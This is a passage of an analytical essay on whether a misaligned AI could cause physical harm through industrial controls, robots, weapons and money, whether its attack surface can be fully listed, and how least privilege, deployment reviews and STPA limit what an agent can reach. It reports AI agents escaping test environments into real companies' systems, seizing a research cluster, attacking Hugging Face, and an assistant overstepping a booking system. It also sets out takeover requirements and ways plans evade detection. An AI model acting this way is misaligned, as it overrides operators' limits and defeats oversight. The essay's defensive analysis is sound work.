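Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, represents industrial machinery. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the first successes by any model. The network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

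*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can investigate this odd result. It also sells security testing to industrial companies, which gives it a reason to publicise alarming figures. The test covered only planning, so it doesn't show that the models could carry out an attack.

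Sabin also warns that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt them. An AI could therefore cause a water shortage without intending to. It might only be exploring a network to finish some other task, as the Claude models were when they entered real companies' systems.

### Official warnings about human attackers

In late July 2026, attackers targeted the operating technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to state officials cited in McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* says officials suspected hackers backed by Iran.

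US agencies issued a broader warning on 19 August. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that unidentified people were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers, which the energy, water and farming industries use. The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring these systems to disrupt them later. They also acknowledged that most users of such controllers don't know theirs are exposed, because an outside vendor created the exposure. Those users can't list or reduce their own attack surface.

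On 5 December, the FBI said that attackers had been using AI tools against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. The bureau did not say who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). One of the tools is ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to test security. It automates attacks from the first scan to the theft of data, but people still choose the targets and supervise, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

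ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, to little effect. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet up to late November found 8,427, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. (Some belong to researchers.)

These warnings show that water and power equipment has vulnerabilities, and that people with little expertise can now use AI to reach them. The warnings all concern human attackers, so they aren't evidence that an AI would choose such targets.

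### Robots and vehicles

An AI that controls a robot has less need of human hands. Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 in July, including a version that can adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for a humanoid robot called Apollo, fitted with different hands for different tasks:

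| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The robot was much better at taking a bulb out than at putting one in. One pair of tasks can't establish a rule, but the difference fits the idea that taking things apart is easier than putting them together.

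Even the highest of these rates would be a problem for a robot with nobody nearby to correct its mistakes. If each attempt has a 92% chance of success, the robot has only about a 43% chance of completing ten in a row (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43).

General-purpose language models can control robots too, not just specialised robotics models, although they may do it badly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, had them control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, and gave each model some practice. At Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected language models to several kinds of robot, including a real four-legged one, in *Claude plays robotics*.

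Self-driving vehicles already have the motors and sensors they need, and their makers can update a whole fleet's software at once. This makes a flaw easy to repair across the fleet, but it also lets whoever controls the updates change every vehicle. Governments have also begun to treat robots as a security problem. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds.

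### Weapons, laboratories and suppliers

Weapons are the most direct link between a computer's output and physical harm. Where a military requires a person to authorise each strike, an AI can't fire on its own, but it may still influence the choice of target. The US military already uses AI to identify and rank targets, and an officer who depends on that ranking may not be an effective check on it.

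*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that ethicists have focused too narrowly on physical weapons that kill autonomously. It focuses on software agents that a military might use to attack infrastructure. The paper also criticizes writers on misaligned AI because they tend to locate the danger in a future superintelligence. It argues that the nature of cyberspace and the abilities of existing systems are dangerous enough. If this is right, a military could arm an AI without giving it control of physical weapons.

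Laboratories and manufacturers increasingly take orders online, and a customer may never meet the people who do the work. Biology is the most sensitive case. The main safeguard there is order screening, in which suppliers of synthetic DNA check each order and the customer's identity before shipping. Screening doesn't depend on detecting misalignment, since a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether a person or an AI placed it.

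### Money and computing power

An AI with money could hire people and buy equipment it can't make. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants a person to approve payments, but wants companies' systems to isolate compromised machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Both recommendations make sense for an office, where reconnecting a computer is easier than recovering a payment. A water company would need more care with automatic isolation, because cutting off the wrong machine could interrupt the supply.

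An AI needs computing power to run, and money can buy more of it for extra copies or longer attempts. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, running one copy continuously for a year would cost about $96,000, so an AI with a modest budget could pay for a few copies but not thousands.

A misaligned AI might also take computing power without paying, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they gained control of one of the company's research clusters. But somebody owns the buildings that house the chips, and somebody pays for the electricity they use. Either might notice the unauthorized use, as OpenAI did after several days.

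### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND, a US research organisation, published a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and the team tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. A disaster didn't count as extinction if it left any lasting human population.

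| Threat | Could an AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Pandemic | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | Industrial production on a huge scale, hidden from international monitors |

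The team judged that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out and that none could happen by accident. It concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
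- the ability to keep going without people to support it

Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

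The study is a useful corrective to stories in which an AI wins just by being clever enough. But extinction is a very demanding test. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would not meet it, because more than 800,000 would survive. The finding about nuclear weapons is therefore not a reason to worry less about preventing nuclear war.

The four requirements are not independent. An AI that was good at persuading people would probably also find it easier to gain control of physical systems, because people run them. If an AI had a 50% chance of meeting each requirement, its chance of meeting all four would therefore probably be higher than the 6% or so expected if they were independent.

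### Is the physical world a bottleneck?

There is a strong argument that the physical world is a bottleneck for a misaligned AI. An AI can copy itself in seconds, but a factory takes years to build, and neighbours, inspectors and suppliers see it going up. Physical experiments use up materials and can't be run thousands of times an hour, so an AI gains much less from searching through many options. Most importantly, people still repair the power lines and replace the failed chips, so an AI that harmed them would lose the maintenance it depends on.

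Sceptics respond that needing human labour isn't much of an obstacle, because anyone can hire it. A contractor can do one harmless-looking part of a job without knowing what the whole is for. AI is already persuasive in conversation. In a British test in July, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Companies are also connecting AI to more machinery each year, so arguments based on what robots can't do may not hold for long.

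Much of this disagreement comes from having different harms in mind. Disrupting a water supply doesn't require an AI to build anything, because the pumps and the network connections already exist, so the bottleneck argument is weak for this kind of harm. The argument is much stronger against the idea that an AI could soon do without people altogether, which RAND's scenarios require.

The disruption a misaligned AI could cause depends mainly on how much machinery a network command can push into a dangerous state without a mechanical limit or an attentive operator stopping it. Nobody has a complete inventory of this machinery, partly because some operators don't know that their controllers are exposed.

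How often people notice something odd and report it matters most for plans that rely on hired help. Suppose a plan needs 20 suppliers, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If each supplier has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. Experiments on persuasion haven't measured this reporting rate, but companies could estimate it by placing harmless orders that look suspicious with their own suppliers.

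A misaligned AI's independence from people would depend largely on whether robots could repair power stations, data centres and one another without help. Success at a simple test task, such as unscrewing a light bulb, is weak evidence of this ability. A robot that could diagnose and fix an unfamiliar broken pump would be much stronger evidence that AI was becoming less dependent on people for repairs.

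## Can the attack surface be listed in full?

With enough effort, the owners of pumps and power stations could track down most of the controllers that outsiders can reach. Some people who study misaligned AI believe that even a very thorough inventory of this kind would leave out openings that a capable AI could use. Their argument has five premises:

1. The world is a rich domain, with too many irregular possibilities for anyone to search fully.
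2. A defender's list contains only what the defender has thought to look for.
3. A capable AI searches more widely than the defender, or in different places.
4. An attacker needs only one opening, while a defender has to close them all.
5. A misaligned AI would have a reason to use an opening it found.

They conclude that no list can put a bound on what a misaligned AI could do. All five premises are at least partly true, but each faces a serious objection, and people often draw stronger conclusions than the argument supports.

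### Moves that nobody could predict

A system is *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't foresee every strategy it might use, usually because it is more intelligent than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. But even a beginner knows that every move will be legal and that Deep Blue will probably win.

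A less capable system can also be uncontainable if it searches possibilities that people don't consider. Layzell's evolutionary search produced a radio without any understanding of electronics.

*Strong* cognitive uncontainability also requires that the system's strategy rely on facts people don't know, so that they wouldn't recognise it as good even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look pointless to them because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature.

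A tic-tac-toe program is containable in both senses, as long as it can't affect anything beyond the board, because people can learn to play perfectly. A chess program is uncontainable in the ordinary sense but hardly in the strong one, since someone who sees its winning line can play it through and check that it works. Most software flaws are similar, because a reviewer can usually confirm a reported flaw by running the program. Kocher's timing attack is closer to the air conditioner example, because a designer who thought of decryption as a single step would have wondered why anyone was measuring how long it took.

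The argument depends only on the ordinary sense, because a list is incomplete if defenders have failed to think of something. The strong sense would matter more to people who review an AI's plans, since they might approve a plan without understanding what it would do. There is little public evidence that any AI can produce such plans. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, investigators could follow what the agents had done once they had the records.

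### An AI with a very narrow job

The richness of the world matters less if an AI can barely affect it. Suppose an AI controls a building's heating and can only choose one of ten temperature settings each hour. There are 10²⁴ possible sequences of choices in a day, far too many to list. But if the lowest setting is 15°C, an engineer can be sure that no sequence includes a setting that would freeze the pipes.

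This assurance covers only the settings, but the AI also runs on a computer alongside other programs. In the Texas tournament, a program won at tic-tac-toe by exhausting its opponents' memory. Arbital points out that every game and every computer is part of the real world, which is far more complicated than the game.

The objection still succeeds for a simple controller that can't do anything clever with its computer, because listing everything it can do is realistic. The objection is much weaker for general-purpose agents, which companies buy because they can read documents, write to people and run programs. An owner could remove those abilities, but then the agent couldn't do most of its work.

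### Had people already found the serious bugs?

One reason for optimism about lists is that many people have contributed to them. In 2022, a critic of a short story about an AI takeover argued that serious undiscovered bugs in the Linux kernel or common processors were implausible, because specialised teams and programs would already have found and exploited any within reach. The critic added that newly discovered hardware flaws had turned out to be minor and hard to use profitably. Others replied that companies were finding serious flaws all the time and selling them to governments instead of reporting them.

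The critic assumes, in effect, that any remaining weakness would already have been found. This reasoning works fairly well until someone invents a better way of looking. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, recounts that Mythos Preview exposed thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. One flaw in OpenBSD was 27 years old, so it had been there for about seven years when Ozment and Schechter reported in 2006 that OpenBSD's supply of vulnerabilities seemed to be shrinking.

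The 2022 claim was therefore wrong about how much remained to be found. A weaker version may still be right, that each thorough search leaves less for the next searcher of similar ability to find. In September, Schneier (2026) predicted that the number of newly found vulnerabilities would keep rising as AI improved, then fall as AI ran out of flaws to find. He didn't know how high the number would go or when it would start to fall. If he is right, a list of the flaws in an old, stable program could become nearly complete, at least until a much better model searched it again.

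### Defenders who run the same search

A capable AI may search more widely than a person, but the defender can use one too. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay that treats AI as a tool people can keep under control, makes this point and gives Google as an example. Google added language models to its tools for fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs.

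A defender doesn't have to find every opening, only the ones the attacker will find. Suppose the attacker's search turns up k openings, and the defender has already found and closed each of them with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker is left with nothing is

qᵏ

If q is 0.9 and k is 10, this is only 35%. If q is 0.99, it is 90%. When both sides use the same model in the same way, their searches should overlap heavily, which raises q. Shared blind spots make it hard to estimate how many flaws remain in a program, but here they help the defender, because an attacker who relies on the model can't use an opening that the model can't find.

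However, q depends on closing openings as well as finding them, and repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper, adds that the developers of open-source software and industrial equipment have limited resources and may have no access to models like Mythos. For their products, q could be low even if a good search would find nearly every opening.

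The defender also has to search the same places as the attacker. An agent working inside a company sees old messages, shared folders and the habits of the people who approve its requests. If the company scans only its code, it leaves out places that its own agent could search.

### Pinball and the limits of planning

Even a machine can search only so many possibilities. Many ciphers use 128-bit keys, of which there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A more intelligent attacker gains nothing by trying the keys in a different order. It has to find a weakness in the cipher or in how someone uses it, and there may be none that it can find.

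*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), part of a project by the research group AI Impacts, argues that even an AI with as much intelligence as the laws of physics allow couldn't predict chaotic systems for long. Small uncertainties in such systems grow exponentially, so weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days.

In pinball, according to Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows by a factor of about five each time it hits a disk. An initial uncertainty of u therefore becomes

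u × 5ⁿ

after n bounces. Since 5¹² is about 244 million, an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks themselves after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces to the forecast.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses this to criticise stories in which an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with the AI taking over the world. The AI would have to predict something unpredictable somewhere along such a chain. Parts of the human brain also behave chaotically, which may limit how precisely anyone can manipulate a person, although people's behaviour is often predictable in practice.

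Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further and argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so people helped by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligent AI. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks their conclusion is probably false, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still gives some advantage where there is chaos.

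*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the argument from chaos would also imply that people can achieve little, since chaos limits their plans too, yet people have achieved a great deal. An AI could also avoid chaotic systems or control them. A double pendulum swings chaotically, for example, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

The limits on prediction rule out long plans that an AI fixes in advance. They hinder an adaptive adversary much less, because it can take one step, see what happened and choose the next. They also hinder the defender, who would have to predict how staff, software and other agents will interact in order to list every opening between them.

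### One opening or many steps

An attacker may need only one opening to get in, which usually gives it an advantage over the defender. But getting in is rarely enough, and if an AI's plan has many steps, the advantage shifts to the defender, who can discover the plan by noticing any one of them. If each step has an independent 5% chance of discovery, a plan of three steps has a 14% chance of being discovered (1 − 0.95³), while a plan of 30 steps has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰).

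This is a good objection to elaborate takeover plots but a weak one when a single action does the damage, such as publishing a secret file. People may also notice suspicious activity without stopping it. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged suspicious activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue. The steps also aren't independent if, for example, an early one gives the AI control of the records that would reveal the later ones.

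Defenders also have to respond in time. If an AI completes all 30 steps overnight, a defender who reads the alerts in the morning is too late to stop the attack, even though each step was a chance to detect it.

### Chess without a rook

Defenders usually start with more resources than the attacker, including ownership of the machines and the power to switch them off. Chess gives a rough idea of how far greater skill can make up for fewer resources, because a strong player can start with fewer pieces than a weaker opponent. A group independent of the main developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, has adapted it to play this way.

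In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem met the program in serious games, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in the 31 games it began without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should score an average of

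1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Leela's score of 71% corresponds to a lead of about 155 points over opponents with an average rating of 2166. It performed at about 2321, the level of a minor master, despite the missing rook.

More time helps the weaker side a great deal. Leela has also played rook-odds games against some of the world's top 50 players with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of 2909. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions of Leela, estimates the difference between the fast and slow games at about 600 rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) equates one point of material, roughly a pawn, with about 70 rating points. On that basis, the extra thinking time was worth between eight and nine pawns, or nearly a queen. This comparison is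 rough because the two estimates come from different versions of the program.

Skill can also make up for only so many missing pieces. A player with only a king cannot give checkmate, however skilled. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook, but drew a match played at an even faster speed when it gave up its queen. In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed to beat it over a series of fast games before one, Jeffery Xiong, won by 20 points to 14.

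In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela in a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something. The players who won mostly did so by simplifying the game.

Practice with a handicap helps too. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a version trained specifically for games with missing pieces beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman while playing without a knight, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. An AI that had often worked under tight restrictions might cope with them better than its general ability would suggest.

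Chess is still a poor model of security in important ways. Both players see the whole board, take turns and obey the rules. A company may not even know it is in a contest, which puts it in a worse position than a chess player. But unlike a chess player, it can call for help or stop the game without losing.

### Does training produce an adversary?

None of this matters much if AI systems have no reason to attack. In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice that people trying to make AI safe should think like computer security experts. He argued that training, unlike computer security, involves no intelligent opponent looking for flaws, because it is a mathematical process that adjusts a model to improve its score.

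Pope's side of the debate accepts that a misaligned AI would be a real adversary. The two sides disagree about how often training produces one. Pope's critics replied that this depends on what developers reward, and that most of the goals developers might reward by mistake would produce a misaligned system.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to explain the danger without assuming ill will. Developers rely on assumptions about what a model will learn. If one is false, a more capable model is more likely to discover this, so the developers would be better off with a less capable one. The essay compares training to an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects that had few adults. He might have hoped for insects that bred less, but in some groups the insects ate more of their own eggs and larvae instead. This met his criterion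 in a way he would hardly have wanted, even though evolution had no ill will toward him.

A commenter correctly objected that a false assumption can cause harm whether or not the system discovers it, and that a system could discover one and do nothing. An autopilot, for example, can crash a plane because of a false assumption it cannot notice. The essay therefore gives a good reason to expect more capable models to put more pressure on false assumptions, but not to expect them to be hostile.

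The incidents of 2026 suggest that an AI doesn't need to be hostile to exploit openings. The Claude models that entered real companies' systems and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used the openings they found to complete a test or score well on it. This supports the premise for agents under strong pressure to succeed, but it doesn't show that an agent would look for openings during routine work it could finish honestly.

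### A claim that no observation can refute

The argument has a weakness that Herley (2016) identified in a more general form in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A failure disproves the claim that a system will never suffer a bad outcome, but no amount of trouble-free use proves it, because the system might fail tomorrow.

If an expert claims that every secure system must have some feature X, refuting the claim would require finding a secure system that lacks X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this didn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure. As a result, people can always add precautions in response to new fears, but no observation can justify removing one.

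The same applies to the claim that a network has an opening nobody has listed. Years of fruitless searching would make it less likely but could not refute it. By contrast, a single unlisted opening refutes the claim that a list is complete. The events of 2026 refuted several specific claims of this kind, such as the assumption that Anthropic's test machines had no internet access. But a year without incidents would not have refuted the general claim that unlisted openings exist, so people should be careful about treating 2026 as a test that this claim passed.

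Proof only partly solves this problem, because it depends on assumptions about what attackers can and can't do. If attackers do something the proof assumed they couldn't, their success shows that the assumption was wrong. But if the proof wrongly assumes they can do something, nothing will reveal the mistake, because attackers who haven't done it may not have tried yet.

Herley's result applies to predictions without a time limit, such as "a capable AI will eventually find a way in", which can never be proven false. Claims about misaligned AI are much more informative when they name the system, the goal and a deadline. For example, "this model will gain control of the Zero Energy network within 24 hours" is false if the model hasn't done so after a day.

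### Unlistable, unlimited and indefensible

People might conclude from the argument that nobody can list every opening in the attack surface, that the AI can do whatever it wants, or that no defence can work. The premises support the first conclusion well for a capable agent with broad access, but they don't establish the other two.

An AI can have options that nobody has listed and still be unable to do most things. For example, it can't try all the keys of a 128-bit cipher or predict where a pinball will be after 20 bounces. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argue that people can prevent this from giving AI dangerous power. For instance, even a very capable agent gains little power if the only system it can break into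 is an empty test machine.

They also argue that few real tasks are like chess, where human slowness is a decisive handicap. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) counters that both predictions are already false or soon will be. That claim is too strong for persuasion. AI has beaten experts at changing opinions and raising small donations, but the researchers in those experiments didn't ask anyone to make a serious sacrifice.

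The reply is more convincing about speed. It points out that human accuracy at predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40%, while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, and that speed wasn't what had held people back. It also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with people assisted by AI, because every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. Kasparov long argued that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

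Whether systems can be defended is a separate question from whether their attack surface can be listed in full. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, comes close to calling systems indefensible when he warns that AI attack tools will improve exponentially and leave "no stable equilibrium to return to", but he also hopes that AI-driven defences will create a new equilibrium. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect perhaps a few years of constant hacks, then a new normal in which developers patch software continuously. A defence can also work against an opening that nobody has listed. For example, a company with an offline copy of its files can recover from their deletion however the intruder got in.

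Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences of this kind. They expect financial controls, safety rules and ordinary cybersecurity to protect against a misaligned AI in several layers, just as they protect against criminals. They also expect companies to test a system in less important work before trusting it with more. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owner would shut it down long before it ran a factory. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero.

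The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both that category and the idea that control is enough without alignment. The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence on control. OpenAI discovered the behaviour before releasing the main model and then locked the model away, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents had already attacked another company. A developer that tests powerful agents therefore needs working defences before the tests begin, when it knows least about what the agents will do.

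## Limiting what an AI can reach without a complete list

Limits on access help protect a company even against vulnerabilities that nobody has listed, as an offline copy of its files does. If an agent cannot reach the payroll system, it can do little with an undiscovered flaw there. The company still has to choose the right limits and have a way to enforce them, but it no longer has to predict every attack.

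### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is the rule that every person and program should have only the access its job requires, for only as long as the job lasts. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in the 1970s for computers that many people shared. Under this rule, an accounts clerk might be able to open the ledger but not the personnel files. Anyone who takes over the clerk's account still can't read the personnel files, even if they used a method nobody has seen before. The rule limits the damage from a takeover but doesn't make the account harder to take over.

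*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, applies the rule to agents. It describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing. For convenience, the company gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews this access only when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the changes come from the agent's own account. A misaligned agent with the same access could do all this without an attacker.

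Least privilege can also prevent harm that nobody foresaw. In another of ASD's examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. The owner might never have thought of this, but the agent couldn't have done it without permission to change the update settings.

The same limits help when an outsider steers the agent. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent sometimes obeys them. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends controls on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

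Users can't always set the limits themselves. In a case that became public in August 2026, an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal, according to ASD (2026). The gym's software, not the user, determined what the assistant could change, and it evidently allowed changes it should have blocked.

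### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Apollo Research has built least privilege into a broader procedure for deciding how to use an AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, intended the procedure for governments to apply immediately. They point out that researchers disagree about which abilities an AI would need to escape human control and how much of each would be dangerous. An AI's surroundings are easier to assess, and people can change them. The procedure covers three aspects of those surroundings.

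*Deployment context* is the combination of what an AI does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. The reviewer first decides whether the context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe harm and might spread too quickly for people to respond. Stix and colleagues suggest treating critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes. The reviewer then asks which other systems a failure could spread to. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

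*Affordances* are the tools and resources an AI could use, such as an email connection or a computer that runs its code. For each one, a reviewer asks whether the task requires it, then considers every action it would make possible and the harm that could follow.

*Permissions* are what the AI is authorised to do with its affordances. An AI that can reach a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them. The reviewer cuts permissions to the minimum and weighs the benefit of each against the loss of human oversight. An AI with permission to run any code, for instance, can act without its user knowing.

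The reviewer should also consider that a future AI might talk people into giving it more affordances or permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

Reviewers who are asked for "every action" an affordance could enable still need a complete list. They can write one for a tool that looks up opening hours, but not for a tool that runs arbitrary code. The step is still useful if reviewers who can't complete the list treat that as a reason to remove the tool or replace it with a narrower one.

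Reviewers can also be wrong about which affordances an AI has. Before the Claude break-ins, reviewers relying on Anthropic's instructions would have recorded that the models had no internet access. They could have found the mistake by trying to open a web page from the test machines.

### An office agent with five tools

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions about their orders and give small refunds. The agent starts with access to email, the web, code execution, payments and the customer database. We can count what it can reach simply, using Manadhata and Wing's three kinds of resource. Here, methods are the operations the agent can carry out, channels are its connections to other systems, and data are the stored items it can read or change. The numbers are invented.

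| Tool | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 4 | 1 | 40 mailboxes |
| Web access | 4 | 1 | 12 saved logins |
| Code execution | 3 | 1 | 20 shared folders |
| Payments | 4 | 1 | 2 bank accounts |
| Customer database | 4 | 1 | 6 tables |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 80 |

The owner now removes or narrows the tools one at a time:

| Change | Methods left | Channels left | Data left |
|---|---|---|---|
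| None | 19 | 5 | 80 |
| Remove code execution | 16 | 4 | 60 |
| Limit web access to reading the shop's help pages | 13 | 4 | 48 |
| Limit email to reading and sending from the support mailbox | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Limit the database to looking up orders and addresses | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Limit payments to refunds from one account | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The agent has lost access to 74% of its methods and 95% of its data, but it can still do its job. It can read a question, look up the order, check the shop's policy, reply and give a refund.

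The number of channels doesn't measure how much the agent can reach through each one. Limiting web access probably improved security more than any other change, because it cut the agent off from almost the whole internet. But the number of channels stayed at four, since a connection to one website counts the same as a connection to millions.

The count also doesn't measure amounts. A daily cap of £500 on refunds would greatly reduce how much the agent could give away, but it wouldn't change any number in the table.

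Tools can be more dangerous together than apart. Looking up addresses and sending email are both routine, but an agent that can do both could send a customer's address to a stranger. The count leaves out all six pairs that the four remaining tools form. Email also gives the agent access to people. It could ask a colleague to run code it can no longer run itself, so the owner might let it write only to customers who have written first.

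Weighting each method by damage and effort, as Manadhata and Wing did, would help a little because a refund would score higher than a help page. It wouldn't identify pairs of methods that are dangerous together, or show whether the limits hold. A flaw in the mail server could restore the agent's access to the other 39 mailboxes, and the total would still leave out any covert channels that nobody has noticed.

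### Starting from the losses

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that safety engineers use to find dangers arising from how the parts of a complex system, such as an aircraft, work together. It is based on a theory called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this theory, a system is safe while it stays within limits called safety constraints, and accidents happen when the people and machines that should keep it there fail to do so, which is possible even if every part works as designed.

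The method of analysis that goes with it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps:

1. Name the losses that nobody is willing to accept, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part, through which commands and with what feedback.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be missing when needed, given when not needed, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
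4. Work out what could cause each of these failures.

For the shop, one unacceptable loss is a stranger getting a customer's details. The hazard is a reply that contains someone else's details, so the constraint is that each reply may include only the recipient's own details. The main command is the manager's order to suspend the agent.

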